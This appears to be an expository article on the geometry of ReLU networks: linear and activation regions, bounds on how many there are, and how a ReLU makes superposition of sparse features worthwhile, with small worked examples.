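# Linear regions, superposition and circular features in ReLU networks

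## Background on ReLU units, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so each layer maps a point in one space to a point in the next. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They would like to tell from the position of such a point what the network has detected in its input, for example that a photograph contains a dog or that a sentence is in French.

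We can describe a point's position in a space by naming the region that contains it or by measuring how far it lies along certain directions. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), these descriptions are closely related because each unit both measures position along a direction and marks a boundary between regions.

### The ReLU unit and its hyperplane

A ReLU unit takes a vector of numbers x, forms a weighted sum of them, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative:

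output = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w is the vector of weights, b is the constant (the bias), and w·x is the dot product of w and x. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the geometry of such networks, calls the unit active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. "On" and "off" mean the same as "active" and "inactive".

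The points where w·x + b equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points towards the side where the unit is on. The unit is off on the other side and on the hyperplane itself. One of the survey's examples includes the unit max(0, 3x₂ − 5), which acts on a plane with coordinates x₁ and x₂. Its boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 5/3. The output is zero below this line and rises by 3 for every increase of 1 in x₂ above it. Changing x₁ never affects the output. We can therefore use one unit's output to work out which side of the boundary a point is on and, if the unit is on, how far the point is from the boundary, but not its position in any other direction.

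A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs, and its width is the number of units in it. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the cut at zero, each layer would compute an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. A chain of affine maps is also an affine map, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything more than a single layer can.

A layer's activations lie in a vector space called its *activation space*, and the network's inputs lie in the *input space*. Suppose a network has two input numbers and a first layer of fifty ReLU units. The input space is a plane. The first layer's activation space has fifty dimensions, but the activations that occur form only a folded image of the plane, and none has a negative coordinate. The boundary of a second-layer unit is a flat hyperplane in this activation space. In the input plane, the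 unit's boundary is the set of all inputs that the first layer maps onto that hyperplane, and this set usually has kinks. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines the input-space boundary of a unit in any layer after the first as a *bent hyperplane*. In this example, the bent hyperplane is straight as long as the same first-layer units stay on, and it can change direction where one of them switches. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) points out that a bent hyperplane can even cross itself or fall into separate parts. A statement about a boundary or region therefore needs to specify which space it lies in.

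Language models are transformers, networks in which layers of the kind just described alternate with attention layers, which mix information between positions in the text. A transformer also has a *residual stream*, a running activation vector for each position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result to it.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. This definition is loose, and attempts to make it precise have had little success. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network may have found but nobody yet understands. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently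 large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They tentatively adopted this last version, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

How a network represents a feature is a separate matter. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, it does so by a direction in activation space. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the activation vector h as approximately a weighted sum:

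h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each wᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ is that feature's value on a given input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, because the hypothesis only requires the activations to be linear in the feature values.

One argument for the hypothesis is that a unit in the next layer computes a dot product, so it can respond in a single step to a feature that lies along a direction. If the unit's weights point along wᵢ and no other features interfere, it switches on once fᵢ exceeds a threshold set by the bias, and the unit's hyperplane is where fᵢ equals that threshold. A feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract. There is also experimental evidence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes work by Arditi and colleagues on several publicly released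 chat models, in which one direction in the residual stream predicted whether the model would refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turned refusal on or off. The effect of changing the direction is stronger evidence than the prediction, since a direction that predicts a behaviour may merely be correlated with it. This evidence doesn't show that the hypothesis holds in general, and some properties, such as the day of the week, seem to need a circle in a plane rather than a single line.

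### Interference, sparsity and superposition

Suppose every feature direction has length 1 and all of them are orthogonal, that is, at right angles to each other. The dot product of wᵢ with h then returns exactly fᵢ. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions. If there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and the same readout gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

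where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the *interference*: the contribution that other active features make to the readout of feature i.

Levine illustrates it with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31. If two neighbouring features are both present with value 1, the readout for either is 1.31 instead of 1. If the two features are not neighbours, their directions are 144° apart and the readout falls to 0.19, close to what an absent feature would give. If all five are present with value 1, their vectors cancel and the activation is at the origin, as it is when no feature is present.

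The arrangement is tolerable only if such coincidences are rare. A feature is *sparse* if it is zero on most inputs, such as a feature for a particular landmark that few sentences mention. If features are sparse, the pentagon mostly represents one at a time, and collisions cause little error on average. Having many dimensions also helps, because for any fixed limit on the overlap between directions, however small, the number of directions that stay within it grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. A layer a few thousand units wide therefore has room for a vast number of nearly orthogonal directions. Small overlaps add up, though, so this room is useful only if few features are active together.

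*Superposition* means storing features along such overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues define it by two conditions on a set of features. The first, interference, is that each feature's direction is not orthogonal to that of at least one other feature in the set. The second, recoverability, is that some decoder, a map from the activation vector back to the feature values, can recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

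Elhage and colleagues define superposition more simply, as a linear representation with more features than dimensions. This usually agrees with the two-part definition of Prieto and colleagues, but not always. Two features in a plane whose directions are 60° apart meet the two-part definition's conditions, although there are as many dimensions as features and a linear decoder can separate the two without error. Conversely, a thousand feature directions in a plane do not meet these conditions if no decoder can recover the feature values. The two-part definition is more useful for the geometry of ReLU networks because it makes explicit that superposition depends on the decoder. Prieto and colleagues call it *linear superposition* when a linear decoder is enough; otherwise, recovery needs a nonlinear step such as a ReLU.

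Experiments on this subject often use *autoencoders* and *principal component analysis* (PCA). An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer, which in these experiments is usually narrower than the input. PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which a data set varies most, so that one can keep only the first few. The two are related. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear model can do no better than store the principal components, whereas in their toy model a ReLU on the output was enough for superposition to appear.

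### Superposition is not a rotation of the axes

A single coordinate of a layer is also called a neuron. Many neurons in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. This does not prove that the network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example that shows why.

If two features with values f₁ and f₂ lie along the two axes of a two-dimensional activation space, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° points the first feature along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71), so the first neuron has the value 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Both neurons now respond to both features. However, the two directions are still at right angles, so the dot product of the activation vector h with the first direction still returns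 f₁ exactly, and rotating back restores the original code. There is no interference and hence no superposition, because superposition depends on the angles between features, and rotation changes only their position relative to the axes.

Whether the axes matter depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues argue that the axes of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the stream, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model. A layer of ReLU units is different, because each unit sets negative values along its own axis to zero. If the rotated code above passed through two ReLU units, the feature values (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would both come out as (0, 0.71), and no decoder could tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a *privileged basis*. They expect it to encourage features to line up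 with neurons, but not to guarantee it.

Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. To establish superposition, however, researchers have to examine the dot products between feature directions. In a trained network those directions are unknown and must be estimated, which can introduce error.

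### Exact results and smooth activation functions

A fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, computes a continuous function made of affine pieces. Each piece occupies a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, in the input space. If one knows which units are on for a given input, one can calculate from the weights the exact affine map that the network applies there. These are mathematical results, and they hold for any weights, trained or random. Huchette and colleagues extend them to convolutional networks and networks with skip connections, which one can rewrite as fully connected networks. The softmax function, which many networks use to turn their final scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, but they describe how to analyse its output from a polyhedral perspective too. The evidence that trained networks represent properties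 along directions is empirical, for ReLU networks as for any others.

Most current language models do not use plain ReLU units. The original transformer did, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts, but BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 replaced them with a smooth function, GELU. The usual choice today is a design called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) says that Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use it. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka counts the switch from functions like GELU to SwiGLU among the minor refinements since GPT-2, but notes that Google's Gemma models have kept GELU.

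A SwiGLU layer computes two linear maps of its input, applies the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to one of them, and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is close to a ReLU for inputs far from zero: it takes 5 to 4.97 and −5 to −0.03. Near zero the approximation is worse, since SiLU takes −1 to −0.27 and has no point at which the unit switches off. *Ghost in the Kernel* observes that a version with adjustable sharpness approaches a ReLU as the sharpness grows, which partly justifies speaking of regions as an approximation. But even with a perfectly sharp gate, the layer would multiply two linear functions wherever the gate was open, so its output there would be quadratic, not affine. The expert layers of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA model, use the square of a ReLU and also have quadratic pieces. Each unit has an exact hyperplane as its boundary, with an output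 that is exactly zero on one side and quadratic on the other.

In a language model, "region" usually means something less strict than a polyhedron on which the network computes an affine map. It may mean a region of a piecewise linear network that approximates the smooth one. Huchette and colleagues trace this method to Hu and colleagues, who used it to count regions. It may also mean a *stable region*, a part of activation space in which small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. Experimenters find stable regions by perturbing activations and measuring the effect, and they cannot compute the edges from a list of which units are on.

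## Linear regions and activation patterns

In a plain ReLU network, we can compute the edges of a region from the weights and the list of which units are on. An input's *activation pattern* is this list for every ReLU unit in the network. The *activation region* of a pattern is the set of all inputs with that pattern.

A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three first-layer units:

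h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

We can write a pattern as three digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so 110 means only the third unit is off. The units switch between on and off at the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only seven of the eight conceivable patterns occur, because 000 would need x₁ and x₂ to be zero or less while their sum was at least 1. The table lists the seven regions, leaving out the boundary lines, and the value of the sum f = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ on each.

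| Pattern | Region | f |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | inside the triangle | 1 |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₂ |
| 011 | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₁ |
| 100 | x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₂ |
| 001 | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |

Even a network with two ReLU units can have an activation pattern that no input produces. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a network whose two units switch between off and on at the parallel lines x + y = −1 and x + y = 0. Any input that turns on the second unit is also on the active side of the first unit's line, so the second unit is never on alone.

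### The affine map on a region

Switching a unit off has the same effect as multiplying its weighted sum by zero. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases of the first layer, and let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. As long as the pattern stays the same, the layer's output is D₁(W₁x + b₁), and the formula no longer contains a ReLU. A network with two hidden layers and a linear output layer then computes

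output = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying this out gives an affine map Ax + c, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃

Adding layers makes the chain longer but does not change its form. Sattelberg and colleagues note that A is also the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, so differentiating the network at a single input gives A.

We now add a second-layer unit, ReLU(f − 2), to the example and treat its output as the network's output. At the input (3, 1), the first-layer sums are 3, 1 and −3, so D₁ has diagonal entries 1, 1 and 0. Multiplying the second-layer weights (1, 1, 1) by D₁ gives (1, 1, 0), and multiplying that by W₁ gives (1, 1), so f − 2 equals x₁ + x₂ − 2. This is 2 at (3, 1), so the second-layer unit is on. The network therefore computes x₁ + x₂ − 2 at this input and at every other input with the same activation pattern.

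The calculation also shows why activation regions are convex. Each first-layer sum is an affine function of the input, so fixing whether a unit is on or off confines the input to a half-space, the part of the space on one side of a hyperplane. Once the first-layer pattern is fixed, each second-layer sum is also an affine function of the input, so fixing a second-layer unit's state adds another half-space. The same holds for every later layer. The activation region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each unit, so it is a convex polyhedron, possibly unbounded.

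For the pattern at (3, 1), the four conditions are x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ > 2. The fourth implies the third, so the region has three sides even though the network has four units. Gaines and Bi find the sides of a region by loosening one condition at a time and using a linear program to check whether a point can move past the original limit. If it can, that condition forms a side, and the region across it has the same pattern except for one unit. They can list every region of a small network by repeating the test on each new region.

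### A boundary that bends

The second-layer unit switches where f = 2. According to the table, this is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 in region 110, x₂ = 2 in 010, x₁ = −1 in 011, x₁ + x₂ = −1 in 001, x₂ = −1 in 101 and x₁ = 2 in 100. The six segments form a hexagon with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, −1). In the activation space of the first layer, the same boundary lies in a single plane, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 2.

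The hexagon is a bent hyperplane, and all six of its corners lie on the first-layer lines, where the gradient of f jumps. Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, under an assumption discussed below, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, except for a set of networks with measure zero.

The hexagon does not cross the triangle, where f is 1 throughout, but it cuts each of the other six regions in two. The network therefore has 7 + 6 = 13 activation regions. Four units could have 16 activation patterns, but three never occur: the two with the whole first layer off and the one with all four units on.

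### Activation regions and linear regions

Inside the hexagon, f is less than 2, so the output is zero. The hexagon contains the triangle and the inner parts of the six other regions. These seven activation regions have different patterns, but the network computes the same function on all of them. Six more activation regions lie outside the hexagon, each with a different affine map. The network thus has 13 activation regions but only 7 *linear regions*.

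In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) define activation regions as the connected pieces of input space left after removing the boundary of every unit, and linear regions as those left after removing only the points where the gradient of the output jumps. Each linear region is therefore a single activation region or several joined together, so a network never has more linear regions than activation regions.

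Joining activation regions can also produce a linear region that isn't convex. If we replace the second-layer unit by ReLU(2 − f), its boundary is the same hexagon, and there are still 13 activation regions. The output is now zero outside the hexagon, so the six outer activation regions form one linear region with a hole in the middle. The seven inner ones each have a different affine map, so there are eight linear regions in total.

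Hanin and Rolnick give two ways in which activation regions can merge. First, two neighbouring regions may have the same affine map because of a coincidence in the weights, which almost any small change to the weights would remove. Second, a whole layer may be off, as in the example. Small changes don't remove this case, because the second-layer unit is still off in an area around the triangle if we alter every weight slightly.

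This matters because many theorems assume that the two kinds of region coincide. Rolnick and Körding state this assumption explicitly and note that it can fail when a whole layer is off. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, assume that regions whose patterns differ in one unit have different slopes, and claim that this holds for all parameters outside a set of measure zero. The example contradicts that claim, since every network close to it also violates the condition. Gaines and Bi describe their regions as the maximal ones on which the network is affine, but they count activation regions. For large networks the difference is usually small. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for generic weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions.

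### Counting the regions of one layer

For a single layer, we can count the regions by adding one hyperplane at a time. The hyperplanes already in place cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two. In the example, the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 make four regions. They cut the third line at two points, and hence into three pieces, so the total rises to 4 + 3 = 7. If R(n, d) is the number of regions that n hyperplanes make in d dimensions, the same argument gives

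R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. For three lines in a plane, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The formula is exact for hyperplanes in general position, a condition that rules out coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point. For other arrangements it is an upper limit.

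If the layer has no more units than the space has dimensions, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern occurs. With more units than dimensions, some patterns are impossible, which limits the combinations of active features that a region could represent. Fifty units have about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns, but on a plane they make only 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 regions. The number of regions is close to nᵈ/d! when n is much larger than d.

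### Folding

Depth can raise the number of regions far above this. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the effect as folding. A simple version needs one input and two units per layer:

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1)

As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes from 1/2 to 1, t falls back to 0. The points x and 1 − x have the same value of t, as if the interval were folded in half. Any function that the later layers compute from t therefore appears on both halves of the interval, with the second half a mirror image of the first.

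If the next layer applies t again, the interval from 0 to 1 splits into four pieces, with slopes 4, −4, 4 and −4. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units each produce 1,024 linear pieces on this interval, whereas one layer of twenty units can divide the whole line into at most 21. The subtraction in t needs no extra units because it is part of the next layer's weighted sums.

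Montúfar and colleagues fold each input coordinate separately, with as many folds as there are units available for it. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers whose widths n₁, …, n_L are all at least d, they show that the maximum number of linear regions is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last layer cuts up the folded space in the ordinary way, and each earlier layer multiplies the number of copies. With two inputs and four layers of sixteen units, the bound is 64³ × 137, or about 36 million. A single layer with the same 64 units makes at most 2,081 regions.

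Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights preserves all of a network's linear regions. The networks with a given large number of regions therefore fill a positive volume of parameter space, though that volume may be tiny.

### Why typical networks have far fewer

Hanin and Rolnick asked how many activation regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. They proved that, in any large enough cube of the input space, the average number per unit of volume is at most

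(TN)ᵈ / d!

where N is the total number of units, which must be at least d, and T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and on how tightly the biases cluster. The depth does not appear in the formula. Apart from T, the bound is the approximate count for one layer of N units.

When a network has a single input variable, every boundary between two activation regions is a point where some unit switches. For the network to have many more regions than units, a typical unit must switch on and off many times as the input increases. Its weighted sum must rise and fall repeatedly, and its threshold must lie within the range of most of those swings. The folding network meets both requirements because its designers chose weights that make every swing cover the same interval and put the threshold inside it. Random weights rarely produce swings that are so large or well coordinated,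 and Hanin and Rolnick expect gradient descent to have trouble finding weights that do.

The theorem doesn't determine what happens during training, because T could become large as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick therefore tested this experimentally. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted the activation regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started near N²/2, which is about 1,800 for three layers of twenty units. Over twenty epochs (passes through the training data) it dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. It also stayed close to its starting level when they trained networks to memorise corrupted or random data, even though extra regions ought to help with that task.

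Later counts by Gaines and Bi agree with this. They trained networks to classify points from three random clusters and listed every region. With two inputs and four layers of sixteen units, the networks had 2,128 activation regions on average. That is close to the 2,081 of a single layer with 64 units, and far below the 36 million that the architecture allows.

### How the regions connect

Most earlier work only counted regions. Gaines and Bi studied how the regions fit together by treating each one as a node in a graph and linking two nodes if their regions share a side. For fully connected networks, they proved two bounds that hold for almost all weights.

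The first bound is that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of input dimensions, whatever the network's width and depth. In the three-unit network without its second layer, nine segments and rays separate the seven regions. Each segment or ray borders two regions, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6. Adding the second-layer unit raises the average to 42/13, or about 3.2, which is still below the limit of 4.

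The proof adds the units one at a time. Each of the hexagon's six sides splits a region in two, so the hexagon adds six regions. It also adds twelve edges, six from its own sides and six because each corner cuts an existing ray in two. That is two new edges per new region, equal to the number of dimensions. Gaines and Bi show by induction that in d dimensions, a new boundary never adds more than d faces for each region it adds. Each face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region cannot exceed 2d.

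The other bound does not depend on the input dimension. It limits the diameter of the graph, the largest number of sides one may have to cross to get from one region to another by the shortest route. With one layer of m units, a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once, so the diameter is at most m. With two layers of m units, the path passes through at most m + 1 first-layer regions and meets at most m straight pieces of second-layer boundary in each. Repeating this argument, Gaines and Bi obtain the bound (m + 1)^ℓ for ℓ layers of width at most m. If the widths differ, one can multiply the factors for each layer. For the example this gives (3 + 1)(1 + 1) = 8, while the actual diameter is 4.

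In experiments on random clusters, Gaines and Bi increased the number of inputs from four to five in networks with four layers of sixteen units. The average number of regions rose from about 624,000 to about 5 million, but the estimated diameter hardly changed, going from 76 to 71. Regions had an average of 7.85 neighbours with four inputs and 9.80 with five, just under the limits of 8 and 10.

Gaines and Bi also looked at where training data lies, using MNIST, the CIFAR10 set of small colour photographs, and a set of California house prices. For the two image sets they examined only the last layers of the network, so those regions lie in an internal activation space, not in the space of images. In all three cases, regions that contained training points tended to have more neighbours than the limit on the average for all regions. They could not fully explain this. Size may be part of the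 reason, since larger regions contain more points and may also have more sides.

### The density of regions near the data

The total number of regions includes many that contain no realistic input, so Patel and Montúfar measure how densely the boundaries lie around the data. They add a little random noise to every bias, calculate the expected area of boundary inside a small ball around an input, and divide by the ball's volume. They include only boundaries where the gradient of the output jumps. As the ball shrinks, the ratio approaches the boundary density at that input. The average density over the data is the network's *local complexity*.

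They derive an approximate formula for this average, a sum over all units i:

Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · gᵢ(x) ]

Here zᵢ(x) is the unit's weighted sum without the bias, ρᵢ is the probability density of its noisy threshold, and gᵢ(x) is 1 if a path of active units leads from the unit to the output and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the data and the noise. A unit contributes most if its sum is close to its threshold for many inputs and changes quickly with the input. The gradient appears in the formula because a steeper sum spreads the threshold's noise over less of the input space. If zᵢ = 10x, for example, noise of size 1 in the threshold moves the boundary by only 0.1. The assumption about slopes does not account for the hexagon in the example, where the second-layer unit blocks the path to the output. The formula handles this case correctly because gᵢ is 0 there, which excludes the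 first-layer lines inside the hexagon.

Patel and Montúfar link this density to learned features through the *local rank*, the average number of dimensions in which the activations of the intermediate layers vary as the input changes slightly. In region 110 of the example, the first-layer activation is (x₁, x₂, 0), which varies in two dimensions. In region 100 it is (x₁, 0, 0), which varies in only one, so the inputs (5, −1) and (5, −3) give the same activation. They show theoretically that networks with low-dimensional representations have lower local complexity. The "features" here are whole activation vectors. A layer with low local rank is sensitive to few directions of change near the data, but it can still represent many properties in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis.

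Humayun and colleagues found that late in training the number of regions near the data falls sharply while the network becomes more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Patel and Montúfar saw a similar fall in their experiments. They also prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, which measures how much the output changes across the data. A low density of boundaries therefore limits the output's average sensitivity. This may explain the greater robustness, but a limit on the average doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular input.

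### Region counts and meaning

The number of linear regions, a common measure of a network's complexity, is a poor guide to how well the network performs. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same encoder with different methods on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and counted the regions on planes through the data. A classifier reached 80% accuracy with about 78,000 regions, while a network trained to place images of the same class close together reached 82% with about 41,000. Two methods that use no labels, MoCo and SimCLR, reached 71% and 76%, but MoCo produced more than four times as many regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl still see the geometry of regions as a promising indicator of representation quality.

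Some regions are also redundant. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the affine maps of trained networks and found that this preserved much of the networks' accuracy. Two regions may therefore count separately even though the network applies nearly the same affine map on both.

The affine maps are also related in a way that a count does not capture. In the example, crossing the line x₁ = 0 from left to right adds (1, 0) to the gradient of f, no matter where one crosses it. Turning on h₂ always adds (0, 1), and turning on h₃ always adds (−1, −1). These three vectors are therefore enough to produce the gradients on all seven regions. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, study such relations in networks without biases. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that under a condition on the patterns, three facts generate all the polynomial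 relations among the maps: each unit contributes the same change wherever it switches on, that change is a matrix of rank at most one, and the map on a region is the sum of the changes from the units that are on in that region. This shared structure is one reason to ask whether regions or directions are better units of explanation.

The arrangement of boundaries contains much more information than the number of regions. Rolnick and Körding show that it usually determines the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to the order of the units and a rescaling of each. Their proof requires linear and activation regions to coincide and the boundaries of connected units to intersect. But even the exact weights are not enough to tell what a unit represents. In the example, h₁ is on whenever x₁ is positive, and the geometry would be the same whether x₁ measured the brightness of a pixel or the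 temperature of a room. To interpret the unit, one has to know which inputs fall on each side of its boundary and what those on the same side have in common.

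## Why a ReLU makes it pay to store more features than dimensions

Researchers do not know beforehand which properties of the input the units in a trained network respond to. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem with a toy autoencoder whose inputs are the features themselves, so its weights show directly how it represents each feature. They used it to test whether training would lead a model to store more features than its narrow middle layer has dimensions.

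### The toy model

An input is a list of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The features are independent of each other, and a small p makes them sparse. The model multiplies the input by a matrix W to get a point h in a latent space of m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. It then multiplies h by the transpose of W, adds a bias for each feature, and applies a ReLU:

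h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the latent space. Output i is therefore ReLU(Wᵢ·h + bᵢ), a ReLU unit acting on the latent space with the feature's direction as its weights. If the model leaves a feature out, Wᵢ is zero and the output is a constant, ideally the feature's average value.

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

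L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ is a fixed number that sets how heavily errors on feature i count. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

### Two features on one axis

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one latent dimension. The latent space is then a line, and W has two entries.

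One option is to place the features at +1 and −1 with zero bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is zero, h is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only x₂ is active or if neither feature is. Errors occur only when both are active. For example, if x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so both are too low by 0.4.

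In general, both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values, which we can call s. For two independent values that are uniform between 0 and 1, s has the probability density 2(1 − s), so the average of s² is

∫ s² · 2(1 − s) ds = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², and there are two outputs, so the loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The alternative is to store only x₁. The model then returns x₁ exactly and always outputs p/2, the mean of x₂, in place of x₂. The loss is the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4 because x₂² has mean p/3.

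Opposed placement is better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. So storing both features is better as long as each is active less than about 57% of the time.

Without the ReLU, the opposed arrangement outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Each output is wrong whenever the other feature is active, so the loss is 2p/3. At every p, this is higher than the loss from keeping only one feature.

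| Arrangement | Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, with ReLU | p²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.27 |
| One feature kept | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.098 |
| Opposed, without ReLU | 2p/3 | 0.067 | 0.60 |

The linear model can reduce its loss from 2p/3 to p/3 − p²/4 by shortening both directions to length 0.71 and adding a bias of p/2 to each output. This only matches the loss from keeping one feature, and each feature has an R² of exactly 1/2. Shi and colleagues show that for features that are either 0 or 1, no linear readout of the opposed arrangement can exceed this R², however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, R² in the example is already 0.95 at p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as p falls.

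### One half of the axis for each feature

The two output units divide the latent axis into two regions. Where h is positive, the unit for x₁ is on and the ReLU holds the output for x₂ at zero, and where h is negative the roles are reversed. Without the ReLU, the whole axis is a single linear region. With zero bias, the outputs are then h and −h, so an x₁ of 0.6 also produces an output of −0.6 for x₂, although x₂ is absent. A bias can correct this at particular values of h but not along the whole axis, because the output for x₁ should equal h where h is positive and zero where h is negative, and no single affine map does both.

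The regions do not restore the information that the latent layer loses. The inputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0) both give h = 0.2, and the decoder reconstructs both as (0.2, 0). This is usually right if the features are sparse. Leaving x₂ out causes an error whenever x₂ is active, so the expected loss is roughly proportional to p. Placing the two features in opposite directions causes an error only when both are active, so the expected loss is proportional to p², which is much smaller when p is small.

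### What the argument assumes

The argument needs sparse features, but how sparse depends on the values they take. If each feature is either 0 or 1, two opposed features cancel completely when both are active, which gives an expected loss of 2p². Shi and colleagues compare this with keeping one feature and outputting zero for the other, which has an expected loss of p, and find that the opposed arrangement is better when p < 1/2. If the model outputs the dropped feature's mean instead of zero, that loss falls to p − p² and the threshold falls to p = 1/3.

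Shi and colleagues also describe a criterion that Scherlis and colleagues derived for a related model with a quadratic objective. It uses the kurtosis, which for a feature with mean zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Otherwise, in the range Scherlis and colleagues analysed, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and zero otherwise has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it meets the criterion if p is below 1/3.

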